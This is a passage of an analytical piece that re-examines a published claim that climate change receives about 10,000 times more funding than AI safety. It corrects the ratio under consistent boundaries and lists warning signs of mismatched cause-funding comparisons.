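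The division is wrong, because $500 billion is about 3,600 times $140 million. The table corrects the other mismatches one at a time.

| Comparison | Climate | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $500 billion a year | $140 million, all years | "10,000" |
| With the division corrected | $500 billion a year | $140 million, all years | 3,600 |
| One year of each, if the grants took five years | $500 billion | $28 million | 18,000 |
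| All the main AI safety donors, 2019 | $500 billion | $40 million | 12,500 |
| Donations on both sides, about 2020 | $6–9 billion | $40 million | 150–230 |
| Donations on both sides, latest figures | $13–19 billion | $1.5 billion | 9–13 |

The $6–9 billion estimate assumes that climate giving in 2020 was half its 2024 level, in line with the finding that it has doubled since. The five years in the third row are only an illustration.

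Two of the errors partly offset each other. Comparing several years of grants with one year of climate finance makes AI look better funded than it was, while leaving out other donors makes it look worse funded. Correcting both gives a ratio of 12,500, which is closer to the published figure than the size of the errors would suggest.

The largest error is comparing climate finance with grants alone. Counting only donations on both sides reduces the ratio at least 50-fold.

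The answer then makes the mismatch worse by concluding that only a little of the $140 million paid for technical safety research. It notes that most of the money went to OpenAI, which had only a small safety team, and to CSET, a research centre that it describes as more concerned with arms races and international power struggles. The conclusion may be true, but a researcher who removes policy work from the AI total should also remove it from the climate total, along with the railways and electric cars.

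Updating one number doesn't fix the comparison. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* later listed more than 320 grants worth over $450 million. The latest climate total, $2,008 billion, is about 4,500 times $450 million, so the gap still seems enormous even though AI safety funding has grown more than 30-fold since 2019.

The answer's main point was that someone who considers climate change more pressing can still agree that AI safety is much more neglected. This is correct, since main-purpose spending on climate change is about 95 times as high as on AI safety (range roughly 30 to 300). For donations, "much" is debatable because the ratio is now 9–13, or less than 5 if the climate total covers only foundations.

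### Signs of an unlike comparison

A reader can spot most mismatches from the wording, before looking up any figures.

| Sign | What to ask the author |
|---|---|
| Only one total is "quality-adjusted" or "aimed at" the worst cases | What was it before the discount, and what would a similar discount do to the other total? |
| One side names a single funder and the other covers the world | How much did everybody else spend? |
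| One figure is "to date" and the other is "a year" | How many years does the first cover, and how much came in the latest one? |
| One side counts people and the other counts dollars | What are the headcounts for both, using the same definition of who works on the problem? |
| One side covers research and the other covers all kinds of work | How much goes to policy, advocacy and training in the first field? |
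| The figures are years apart and one field is growing fast | What are the totals for the same year? |
| The author calls one cause more neglected but gives no figure for the other | Which total did you have in mind? |
| The larger figure is money that creates the danger | Is this a point about neglect or about the size of the risk? |

The last sign is common in writing about AI. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the grantmaking platform Manifund, puts spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on AI safety. The ratio is still in that range, at about 350, if AI development is measured by the four largest technology companies' planned capital spending. The ratio is useful for showing how fast the technology is outgrowing the work to make it safe, but it can't be compared with a ratio of spending on two causes. The talk also puts non-profit spending on climate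 change at about $10 billion a year, a figure that can be used to compare causes.

A very large ratio is a reason to check a published comparison. In the current totals, the largest ratio between any two of the four causes under the same boundary is about 1,100 to 1, between the highest estimate of climate donations and the lowest estimate of nuclear donations. A published ratio of several thousand to one probably comes from measuring the two causes under different boundaries.

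Agreement between two publications may mean little if both took their figures from the same source. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* repeats the $1.6 trillion and under-$10 billion figures because it is the 80,000 Hours chapter under another title. Readers can check for this by tracing each number to where it first appeared.

Even a comparison of the same kind of funding can go out of date. Coefficient Giving compares philanthropic funding for AI safety with that for cutting climate risk, which it puts at about $9–15 billion in 2023. The comparison is sound because both figures cover donations, although the climate range appears to include gifts from individuals, which barely appear in AI totals. The year of the AI total makes a bigger difference, since the climate range is 18 to 30 times the total for 2025 but only 6 to 10 times the total for 2026.

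The most useful question for any author is how small the ratio could get before the conclusion changed. An author whose conclusion needs a fivefold gap between climate and pandemic spending can accept most of the corrections above, but one who needs a 100-fold gap has to justify comparing a discounted pandemic total with undiscounted climate finance.
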